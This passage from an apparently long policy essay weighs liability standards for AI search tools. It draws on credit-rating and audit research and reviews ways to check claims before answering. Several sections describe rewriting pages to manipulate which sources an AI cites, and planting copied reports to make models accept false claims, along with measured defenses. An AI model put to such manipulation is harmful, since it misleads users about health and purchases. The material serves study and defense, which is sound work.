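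Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), studied 26,625 rating announcements for companies outside finance between January 2006 and May 2012. They attribute any effect mainly to these other provisions, because the agencies had escaped the Section 11 change. They counted a "false warning" whenever a bond with a junk rating did not default within a year. They also measured how far prices fell after a downgrade, because investors should react less to a downgrade that contains little information.

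| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act | Change after adjusting for companies' finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− (higher) | Odds of a junk rating 1.19 times as high |
| False warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% | Odds of a false warning 1.84 times as high |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% | n/a |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% | n/a |

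Average ratings rose and false warnings became less common, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. Companies' finances had improved after the recession, and Dimitrov and colleagues argue that ratings should have risen further. Their conclusion that ratings became stricter therefore depends on their statistical model of what rating each company deserved.

They suggest that agencies became too cautious because an investor may sue over a high rating if the company defaults, but hardly anybody sues over a low rating if the company survives. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small share, and where S&P and Moody's therefore had more reputation to protect. That comparison relies on Becker and Milbourn's interpretation of Fitch's share, which the result from Bae and colleagues puts in doubt.

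The false-warning measure is weaker than it sounds because very few junk-rated companies default within a year. Almost every junk rating therefore counts as a false warning, and the measure largely repeats the finding that ratings were stricter. The result did hold when the researchers allowed two years for a default. The study also could not detect a reduction in the opposite error, which was the one Congress was worried about, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act.

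### Rival readings of the same law

The fall in price reactions is harder to dismiss, but a later study had a different result. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam examined 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014 and treated the financial crisis as a separate period. Prices reacted to downgrades most strongly during the crisis. Compared with the years before the crisis, reactions after Dodd-Frank were 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points larger for simple bonds. They did not change significantly for complex bonds, such as those issued by banks or by companies with many lines of business.

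The choice of baseline may explain much of the conflict. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period, 2006 to July 2010, includes the crisis, so a return to normal could look like a loss of information. However, they controlled for economic conditions and still found the effect. Jankowitsch and colleagues also note that Toscano (2020) concluded that ratings had become more informative.

On this account, an agency weighs the cost of investigating against what it can gain from an easy rating. Dodd-Frank made easy ratings less attractive through liability and by removing some rules that forced investors to rely on ratings. This was enough to make investigation worthwhile for simple companies, where it is cheap, but not for complicated ones. If this is right, the same liability rule could improve the checking of simple claims but have no effect on the checking of difficult ones.

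The weaker reactions that Dimitrov and colleagues found may also reflect agencies' loss of private information rather than fear of lawsuits. The Act ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) describes research in which downgrades became less timely as agencies received less private bad news. Even a careful agency will tell investors less if it learns of a problem late.

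The Dodd-Frank Act may have harmed some borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. They think the low-rated companies feared a further downgrade, whether or not it was deserved.

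Together, these studies leave open whether more liability made ratings better or worse. They are stronger evidence that the effect of liability depends on how easily the gatekeeper can check claims and whether the law also penalizes it for being too harsh.

### Which of these causes apply to AI tools

The maker of the lung pill doesn't hire or pay the AI intermediary, so the conflict of interest behind the fake pollution readings and the higher S&P ratings is absent, at least for claims that reach the answer through ordinary web pages.

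Advertising brings back some of that conflict of interest, because an operator that earns a lot from supplement makers' ads has a reason not to tell users that most supplement claims lack evidence. A referral commission would be worse, because the operator would earn it only if the user bought the supplement, and so would be paid for a favorable answer, as the auditors in Gujarat were. The research on Moody's shareholders suggests checking the operator's investments and partnerships too. None of these studies involved AI tools, so they give reasons to test for bias but don't prove that it exists.

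One advantage of a subscription is that the user pays, but the Egan-Jones result suggests that customers who want a convenient answer can also be a problem. Someone with a cough may prefer a tool that names a pill to one that reports finding no independent evidence for any pill.

Competition between AI companies could have the same effect. Users may switch to a rival if a check delays the answer or makes it less confident, while the benefit of a more reliable answer is hard for them to see. The comparison with equity analysts suggests that this will vary by subject. A user who asks when a train leaves will soon find out whether the answer was right, so competing companies have a reason to get it right. Becker and Milbourn's explanation of bond ratings better fits a question about a lung pill, where the user may never find out.

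Adverse selection applies even though promoters don't ask the AI intermediary for approval. A company with a real trial and a good reputation can rely partly on coverage by others, while one with an invented trial has to buy its forty articles. If the intermediary doesn't check claims, the ones promoters worked hardest to place may be less reliable than average, as TRUSTe's certified sites were. But plenty of honest companies also pay for GEO, and nobody has measured the difference in reliability.

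An AI intermediary would find it harder to avoid liability the way the rating agencies did, by refusing to be named. An agency could keep its rating out of a filing and still sell it, but an AI operator that stopped answering questions about supplements would have no product to offer on that subject. It could more easily give vague answers or leave out small companies. Dimitrov and colleagues' explanation would predict this behavior if the law punished the operator only for repeating false claims.

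Random assignment and central pay, two of the four changes in Gujarat, addressed clients' power over their auditors, which is not the main problem here. Surprise rechecks would be easier to apply to AI tools. An outside body could independently investigate a random sample of the claims in a tool's answers, and it would need to check far fewer than 20% of them. If 5% of claims were false, a random sample of 2,000 would usually estimate that share to within one percentage point, even for a tool that repeated millions of claims a day. The estimate alone might change little, though, since the Gujarat plants that cleaned up were mostly those that expected to be punished.

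## What an AI system can check before it answers

An outside body that rechecks a sample of answers finds errors only after somebody has read them. The AI intermediary can check a claim earlier, before it answers. This table sets out five kinds of check, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, with the result each would probably give for the lung pill:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the lung pill |
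|---|---|---|---|
| Source matching | The answer and the pages it cites | Supported, unsupported or contradicted | Passes |
| Commercial interest | A page's text, links and code | An estimate of whether somebody paid for it | Passes if the articles hide the payment well |
| Copies and coordination | Many pages and the histories of the accounts behind them | Groups of pages with a common origin | Forty articles shrink toward one source |
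| Register lookup | The name or number of a trial, company or product | A record, or nothing | No trial found |
| Truth checking | The claim and a fresh search for evidence | Supported, refuted or undecided | No independent evidence |

### Matching the answer to its sources

Xu and colleagues used an automatic source matcher to find that about 89% of the claims in AI Overviews matched the cited pages. A language model split each overview into single facts and compared each fact with the full text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98; the other two were too lenient. The matcher's accuracy was about 95.6% after weighting by how often each verdict occurred.

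The model did less well at splitting the overviews into facts. In a sample of 100, it left out about 17% of the facts, so a tool that relied on this method would show users some statements it had never checked.

Overall, 11.0% of the claims failed, but the rate would fall to about 5.3% if the social media pages that the matcher skipped supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. About 42% of the overviews matched their sources completely, while 2.7% matched on fewer than half of their claims. An operator could withhold that 2.7% and still show nearly all of its overviews.

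Source matching can also reject a correct answer because the page has changed. Only 48% of claims about climate matched their sources, mainly because many were weather forecasts and the pages had updated before the researchers read them. An operator would avoid most of this problem by comparing the answer with the text its model had just used.

Newer models still make such errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites the company Vectara's leaderboard, on which the latest models from four large American developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. The paper's own method breaks a claim into parts and checks each part with more than one independent checker. It does as well as the best published checkers on a public benchmark for comparing claims with a document.

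Matching an overview more closely to its sources would not improve the sources. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between how closely an overview followed its sources and how credible those sources were.

### Signs that somebody paid

The code of some pages reveals a commercial interest. Wen and colleagues want AI tools to label answers that rest on such pages, using fairly unambiguous signals such as affiliate codes in links, markup that declares a link sponsored, and machine-readable funding data. The tool has already downloaded the page, so this check takes almost no extra work. But it mainly catches businesses that disclose their interest, and the agency behind the forty articles would leave the markers out.

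Finding undisclosed advertising is much harder. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 4,992 posts collected from Rednote, a Chinese social network full of product recommendations. Human annotators judged 12.3% of the posts to be covert advertisements. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o found 84% of the covert advertisements, but only 46% of the posts it flagged were advertisements. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92%, but only 27% of the posts it flagged were advertisements, which means it also flagged about a third of the honest posts.

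These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. A small model trained on the dataset also beat all the larger models that weren't. But annotators working alone got only 78% of the test questions right, compared with 94% when three annotators voted on the harder posts. A post may not contain enough evidence to show whether its author likes the product or is being paid to promote it.

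The low share of correct flags comes partly from arithmetic. If a share p of pages is planted, and a detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of honest pages, then

share of flags that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

A detector that catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones can still be wrong about half the pages it flags. If 50 of 1,000 pages are planted, it flags 45 of them and about 48 honest pages. The share of flagged pages that are planted rises to 82% if 20% of all pages are planted, and falls to 15% if 1% are. For 90% of flagged pages to be planted when 5% of all pages are, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of honest pages.

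If only half the pages a detector flags are dishonest, banning them all would remove as many honest firms as dishonest ones. The detector is more useful for choosing which pages to check more thoroughly. In the example, it narrows 1,000 pages to about 93 and misses only five of the 50 planted ones.

### Pages that a machine wrote or polished

A promoter who wants forty articles quickly will probably use a language model, so a tool might treat machine-written text as a warning sign. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, Pangram classified about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

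Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, the true proportion of cited pages written by AI would be nearer 23%. Blocking a few well-known sites would hardly help, because 97% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains.

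Machine-written text can be accurate, though, and people also write paid falsehoods. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) target pages rewritten to make an AI tool more likely to use them, which is closer to the problem. For each question, they give the tool ten pages, one of which they have rewritten using one of seven GEO methods. The tool passes five pages to a language model, and the attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a source.

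The researchers' defense re-ranks candidate pages with a model trained to put ordinary pages above rewritten ones. It also gives the language model written guidance on handling sources, which the system compiled by comparing its earlier successes and failures. Across five models, the defense cut successful attacks from 50.3% to 6.2%, while scores for answer quality barely changed. It also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it.

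They measured each part separately on GPT-5.5. The last column compares the use of unaltered pages with an answer written when none of the ten had been rewritten:

| Defense | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| A plain warning to the model | 36% | 72% |
| New ranking only | 10% | 99% |
| Written guidance only | 10% | 78% |
| Both parts | 5% | 87% |

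The plain warning is a poor tradeoff because it made the model use all pages less, including unaltered ones. The new ranking achieves most of the reduction in attacks without this drawback. Adding the guidance halves the remaining attacks but also reduces the use of unaltered pages by 12 percentage points.

This defense responds to style. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so truth checking would have found nothing wrong, and the experiment does not show that the defense stops false claims. The defense may also disadvantage honest firms. If all ten pages had an equal chance, each would reach the model half the time, so a rewritten page's 6% success rate may be well below what the original would have achieved. The benchmark doesn't count this as harm because it treats every rewritten page as an attack, but a small company that paid a GEO firm to explain a real trial more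 clearly would consider it harm.

### Five pages or one source

Counting the pages that agree with a claim is a sound way to judge it only if the pages are independent. Suppose a tool gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent page that repeats the claim triples the odds. Five independent pages multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If one source wrote the claim and the other four pages copied it, the odds triple only once, to 1 to 3, and the tool should give the claim a 25% chance.

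Even one tripling is too much for a paid article. A page is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. The lung pill's maker would have bought the forty articles whether or not the trial had taken place, so the tool's confidence in the claim should stay at about 10%.

Language models often don't reason this way. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

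| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labeled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were not telling true claims from false ones. Copies strongly affected the answers of Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim after a single report, so detecting copies would help it little. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when three copies came from one outlet instead of three, which may help explain why promoters spread their articles over many accounts and sites. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that repetition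 changed models' answers more often than varied evidence did, although varied evidence had more effect when there were only one or two documents.

Telling the model that some reports are copies is not a reliable solution. When a note said that the reports came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also every true one. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly observes that such an instruction can reduce the weight given to evidence that isn't a copy. It also describes systems that avoid the problem by keeping one source from each related group.

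Metales and colleagues tested that approach on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Showing phi4 one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points, and by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

The software must first identify which articles are copies. A detector that compared five-word sequences linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A second test compares names, dates and figures, and classifies an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these are new. It caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded versions, depending on the model, and wrongly linked only one of 100 independent reports. When the rewriting model added invented details, the share caught fell to 74%.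 The test also identified only 17% of the articles that different outlets had based on the same agency story or press release.

Missed copies matter most when a tool requires a minimum number of sources. If the lung-pill articles were lightly edited copies of one original, and the detector had an 8% chance of missing each of the 39 copies, the chance that at least one would pass as a second source is 1 − 0.92³⁹, or 96%. The maker can defeat a two-source rule by buying more articles. If the agency wrote each article separately from the same instructions, there might be no copying to find, and Metales and colleagues regard that kind of coordination as an unsolved problem.

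Tang and colleagues recommend looking at the publishers as well as the text. They propose counting a coordinated cluster as one source, which an AI provider could do by merging copies and near-identical titles before the model writes its answer. They also want providers to weigh the history of the account that published a page, as well as the website that hosts it. Merging titles alone would achieve little, since only 14% of the network's placements had a near-identical title on another account. The network also changed its article formats after it was publicly exposed, but coordination between accounts is harder to disguise.

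An AI system can't rely on a website's credibility score alone. Xu and colleagues could find a score for only 60% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and many of the pages without a score were on social platforms or companies' own sites. When a platform where anyone can post does have a score, the same score applies to all its authors.

A search company may not be able to see the full history of an account on another company's platform, but some search companies own platforms they cite. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, ran 500 translated questions in the summer of 2026. Baidu's most-cited host supplied 27.1% of the sources in its Chinese overviews, compared with 6.6% for the leading host in Google's. Baidu's encyclopedia, its question-and-answer site and its publishing platform Baijiahao were among the hosts it cited most. That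 concentration makes it easier to get a claim into Baidu's overviews through one platform, but it also means Baidu could examine many of the accounts itself.

### Looking for the record

A register lookup is cheap and replaces a judgment about a page with a simple question, such as whether the trial exists or whether the firm has a license. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools that verify citations, which is much the same task as verifying a trial that an article cites. Tools that followed fixed rules cost a fraction of a cent per citation, while language models cost about 100 times as much. Letting a model carry out several steps of research multiplied the cost by a further two to five without a proportional gain. Higher-priced models did not consistently raise fewer false alarms either, as the most expensive model had an average rate and one of the cheapest had the second-lowest.

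There is much less evidence on lookups of companies and products. In the network study, the assistants searched the general web and usually mentioned a stock-advisory firm's regulatory penalty. A tool that always checked the regulator's own list when asked about an investment firm might have mentioned the penalty every time.

Finding no record of a trial is stronger evidence that it was invented when the register is more complete. Suppose that 80% of real trials of this kind are registered and that invented trials never are. If a tool initially puts the chance that a trial is real at 50%, it should lower that estimate to about 17% after finding no record, because 10 of every 60 claimed trials missing from the register would be real. If only 40% of real trials were registered, it should lower the estimate only to about 38%.

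A matching registration number can also mislead, because the maker could quote the number of a genuine trial of another product. The tool therefore has to check that the product and sponsor match too. A register entry shows that somebody planned a trial, but not necessarily that the pill worked.

### Searching for independent evidence

In truth checking, the system checks whether the pill helps the lungs, not just whether the articles contain that claim. The small experiment in *DREAM* showed that this can work where source matching fails, but it did not test the checker against planted evidence.

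The easiest check is to ask a model whether the claim fits what it already knows. Metales and colleagues tried this with false claims about well-known facts and with genuine changes to such facts. Without any report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of each. After three differently worded reports, it accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the genuine changes. It still rejected genuine changes almost as often as false claims, so a model's existing knowledge is a bad test of claims about a trial that finished last month.

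A second search engine may not provide independent confirmation of a claim. Li, Guan and colleagues found that Baidu's and Google's Chinese overviews shared only 3.2% of their source hosts, yet their answers to the same question were usually similar in meaning. Both may have been right, but different websites can also carry the same article. Most of the assistants that cited the GEO network did so through copies on other sites. A system checking whether a claim is true therefore needs to use the copy detector too.

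### What the operators say they do

Operators' public statements focus on the easier checks. Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" and appear when its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It also says it limits them for "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". Xu and colleagues, who quote these statements, found overviews for 26.6% of trending health searches, about twice the average rate. Grossman and colleagues found them for 93.8% of a set of political questions. Any limits Google applies therefore do not keep overviews off sensitive subjects.

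Google tells website owners that its systems block spam. OpenAI asks users to open the cited sources, and Microsoft describes keeping outside content separate from the user's instructions. In these statements, none of the companies promises that its tool will test a source's claim against other evidence, or explains how the tool treats a group of pages from one promoter.

### Whether checking every answer is affordable

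*GauntletScore* argues that a safeguard fails if it depends on a tired person remembering to check, so software has to check every claim every time. *Attacks by Content* (2025) instead suggests that AI agents choose which claims to investigate, as human fact-checkers do, according to the stakes and how certain they already are, because finding evidence can take a lot of resources.

At published prices, checking every claim in an average AI overview would cost between 13 and 39 cents. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system built on small models, cost about $1 per 100 claims, compared with $3 for GPT-4o with web search, and the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected contained 12.9 claims on average. If each of Google's 2 billion users saw one overview a day, checking them all would cost $258 million a day even at ClaimCheck's price, or about $94 billion a year.

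Checking only selected claims would cost far less. If one overview in ten contained a single claim worth investigating and the rest contained none, checking them at the same price would cost $2 million a day. Reusing the result when a claim recurs would reduce that further.

Google would also pay less than these prices. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that web searches, bought from an outside supplier at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the cost of fact-checking an article. Google has its own search engine, so it doesn't need that supplier. Better methods can also reduce the cost. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks statements in reviews of scientific papers, matched GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, although other cheap methods lost accuracy.

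*GauntletScore* and *Attacks by Content* disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different checks. *GauntletScore* compares a claim with a document the tool already has, which requires no search and could reasonably be done for every claim. *Attacks by Content* is about finding new evidence, where it makes more sense to choose which claims to check.

Fewer figures are available for delay than for cost. *HALLMARK* reports that one of its checkers takes about one second per citation on average. A tool can run many lookups at once, so checking thirteen claims need not take thirteen seconds, but the user would wait longer for research in which each search depends on the last.

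According to *VEX-Bench*, the cheapest models could write a misleading article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it cost more than 20 cents. At those prices, the agency could generate forty articles about the lung pill for 4 cents, and the AI intermediary would pay more than $8 to check them one by one. But all forty cite the same trial, so the intermediary would only need to look up that trial once.

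## Standards based on labels, complaints and matching sources

Looking up one trial takes little effort, but the law could let an AI intermediary recommend the lung pill without doing so. The law could require the operator only to warn users and show its sources, to act on complaints, or to ensure that its answers match the pages they cite. None of these standards would make the operator find out in advance whether a source is true.

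### Warnings and links

The least demanding standard requires the operator to tell users that AI can make mistakes and to link to the pages each answer draws on. Google argued for much the same standard in Munich. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd 2026) quotes the warning Google relied on: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses".

The best argument for this standard is that users know how much depends on an answer, and the operator usually doesn't. Someone choosing a medicine can open the links, which someone settling a bet may not need to do. The standard also costs the operator almost nothing and doesn't require it to leave out any true claims.

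Many users know that AI makes mistakes. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Several of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in the results.

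The main objection is that people rarely open the links. The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) explain the study's method in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, collected the results pages for their 68,879 Google searches in April, and found an AI Overview for about 18% of the searches. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages.

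The researchers could match clicks only to the first three links in each overview, and some overviews may have changed by April. But even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be low.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the type of query and each person's habits, but they don't prove that overviews caused the change, because Google may show overviews mostly for questions that need little further reading. The randomized experiment that Xu and colleagues cite is better evidence of cause. In that experiment, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%, and users were no more satisfied. *Impact of AI Search Summaries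 on Website Traffic* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users over two weeks.

The survey and the browsing data could both be right. If 75% of people check one answer in fifty, they check only 1.5% of all answers. Some also check by running a new search instead of opening a cited page.

A low rate of checking would matter little if people checked the answers that were wrong. In the survey, 11% of people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on suspicion may miss errors that are hard to spot, and nothing in the lung-pill answer looks suspicious.

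### Better links and better warnings

Operators could design the links better, but this may not lead many people to open them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. Some saw no sources, and the rest saw them in one of four layouts. People moved the cursor over source details about 25 times when these were always visible, and about four or five times when they had to open or hover over something to see them. In every layout, they clicked on fewer than one source on average, even though they had been told to use credible and accurate information.

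*Attribution Gradients* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence for citations that open in stages inside the answer, showing first an excerpt from the source and then evidence from the works that source cites. In a lab study, people who used this design corrected AI-written claims much better than people who questioned a chatbot about the papers, with about as much effort. For the lung pill, the second stage would lead the user to look for the trial and find nothing there. But the result may not apply to someone with a cough, who wants an answer and, unlike the people in the lab, has not been given a claim to correct.

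Links can also make users more trusting without making them more careful. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI Overviews. Reference links increased trust, and invalid or made-up links increased it as much as valid ones. For a reader who doesn't open them, the links work like a TRUSTe seal given to every applicant. The experiment also offers some support for labels, because people trusted identical text less when told AI had produced it.

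General warnings about errors have less support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI mistakes and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better.

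When a warning appears on every answer, users cannot use it to tell which answers are wrong. If 5% of answers are false, 5% of those with the warning are false too. The warning can make people more careful in general, but it gives them no reason to check an answer about a lung pill more carefully than one about the weather.

Boyd compares Google to a friend who confidently gives wrong directions to a restaurant and then adds that nobody is perfect. That disclaimer doesn't excuse the friend, who still owes an apology. The comparison is persuasive when the AI made the mistake itself, but we would blame the friend less for passing on directions from the restaurant's owner. Courts may not accept a disclaimer either. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the tribunal in the *Air Canada* case held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

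The lung-pill answer easily meets this standard, and opening its links would seem to confirm the claim. This kind of checking may work particularly poorly for health questions, because *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews on health cite more commercial and lower-quality sources than traditional search does.

### Disclosing a commercial interest

A label could instead tell users who stands to gain from a claim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw only a label stating that the content was AI-generated. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

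In an experiment closer to shopping, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 readers to choose an e-book they could keep. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. They told another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".

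| Experiment | What users were told | Measure | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI produced the content | Change in opinion on a 100-point scale | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | Change in opinion on a 100-point scale | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot would promote books marked "Sponsored" | Share choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |

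The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Disclosure worked much better in the political experiment, perhaps because users read the actual instructions, or because people resist persuasion more about their political opinions than about their choice of a free book. In both experiments the chatbot had instructions to persuade. An AI intermediary that repeats the lung-pill claim has no such instructions, so its label would have to describe the maker's interest, which the operator would first have to know about.

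Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, set out when an answer leaves out something it should have disclosed. They define four variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: the source has a relationship with the product (I), the answer adopts the source's claim (A), the relationship matters to how a reader should take the claim (M), and the answer discloses it (D). Then

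omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

If any of the four values is unknown, the result is "unresolved". For the lung pill, A and M are 1 and D is 0, but the agency has hidden the payment, so the operator can't tell whether I is 1. The result is therefore "unresolved", which at least avoids treating the articles as independent. Zhou and colleagues tested the logic on artificial records, not on real web pages or users.

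A law that required disclosure only of known relationships would mostly affect honest businesses and might even help dishonest ones. In an experiment with 5,271 people, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2019) found an "implied truth" effect, in which people thought false headlines without warnings were more accurate when other false headlines carried them.

That reaction can be rational. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recommendations are paid, and labels identify 120 of them. Of the 880 without a label, 80 are paid, or about 9%, compared with 20% before labeling. Readers are right to trust the unlabeled recommendations more on average, but they would also trust the 80 hidden advertisements more, including the one for the lung pill.

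If AI intermediaries guessed more readily about which pages need labels, they would also label honest pages. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that correct source labels helped only modestly, while incorrect ones distorted people's judgment of the advice.

### Acting on complaints

Under a notice-based duty, the operator must correct or remove a claim once someone reports it as false or unlawful, but has no duty to act before then. This approach is attractive because the complaint identifies the disputed claim and may come with evidence, so nobody has to examine millions of claims.

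Relying on complaints suits people defamed by an answer. The Munich publishers knew that they weren't running a scam, had the records to show it and had good reason to complain. A business that searches for its own name monthly should notice a persistent false accusation within about a month, unless the accusation appears only when people word the question differently.

A buyer of the lung pill is in a much worse position. They would have to discover that the trial never took place, remember that an AI tool had recommended the pill, and care enough about the price of a bottle to complain. If one in 10,000 people who see the answer does all this, the tool will on average give the answer 10,000 times before the first complaint, by which time some of those people may have put off seeing a doctor.

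Besides buyers, a rival supplement maker that loses sales to the pill can complain, as can doctors, journalists and consumer groups, who may recognize a false health claim. Their complaints would make the duty more useful for popular products. But these groups are less likely to notice an obscure pill that appears only in answers to a few unusual questions, and GEO firms deliberately write for such questions.

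Even a prompt complaint may achieve nothing if the operator only has to compare the answer with its sources. Grünecker reads the Munich ruling as suggesting that operators may have to make this comparison after a complaint. For the lung pill, the operator would find that all three articles mention the trial and could reject the complaint. A notice-based duty protects buyers only if a complaint requires the operator to investigate the claim itself.

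### New wording and false complaints

The host of an ordinary website can delete a page after a complaint. Deleting an AI answer does little, because it may never appear again in the same words. Blocking the exact sentence would fail as soon as the tool reworded it, and blocking the three cited articles would still leave the other thirty-seven.

The operator could instead record the rejected claim that a trial supports this pill, and compare new answers with it. European law already partly supports this approach for hosts. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court can order a host to remove equivalent statements as well as identical ones, as long as the host doesn't have to assess the differences for itself. An AI tool's paraphrases will often need such an assessment. For example, a broad block on the publishers' name and the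 word "scam" would also remove an accurate report that a court had rejected the accusation. A block may also become outdated, since the pill's maker could run a real trial.

Firms can also use complaints to remove honest criticism. The stock-advisory firm in the network study would presumably prefer AI tools not to mention its regulatory penalty. Suppose an operator thinks a firm's complaint has a 2% chance of being justified. Keeping the criticism would cost the operator $50,000 if the complaint were justified, and removing it would cost $5 in lost use. The expected cost of keeping it is $1,000, so the operator removes criticism that it considers 98% likely to be true.

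The law could reduce this problem by requiring complainants to identify the statement, provide evidence and pay a penalty if they knowingly make a false complaint. The DSA makes online platforms temporarily stop processing notices from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. That doesn't deter a firm that needs only one complaint to succeed, and an AI search tool may not count as an online platform. The author of the criticism could defend it, but only if the operator tells them about the complaint. Otherwise they may never learn that AI answers have stopped mentioning the criticism.

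### Requiring every statement to match its source

A source-matching standard requires every statement in an answer to have support from a cited page. Of the three standards, it has the strongest case as a legal minimum. The operator has both texts, comparing them takes little work, and a court can repeat the comparison without deciding what is true. The standard also covers mistakes that only the operator can prevent, such as fabricated accusations, which have no other author for the victim to sue.

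The standard would have caught both the claim that AXS was selling Coachella tickets and the Munich overview, whose first source never mentioned the publishers. Software still misses some errors, so the law would have to decide whether a good system is enough or the operator must pay for each error it misses.

The lung-pill answer would still pass, and this gap may matter even if the rule is otherwise useful. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that greater accuracy can itself do harm by giving users a false sense of certainty. Suppose source matching reduces wrong answers from 12% to 6%, but the share of people who act on an answer without checking rises from 40% to 80%. The share of answers that are wrong and acted on without a check would stay at 4.8% (0.12 × 0.40 = 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048). Such a large rise in trust seems unlikely, and the argument is theoretical, but it is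 still a reason not to let operators advertise source matching as proof that an answer is true.

### "The maker says"

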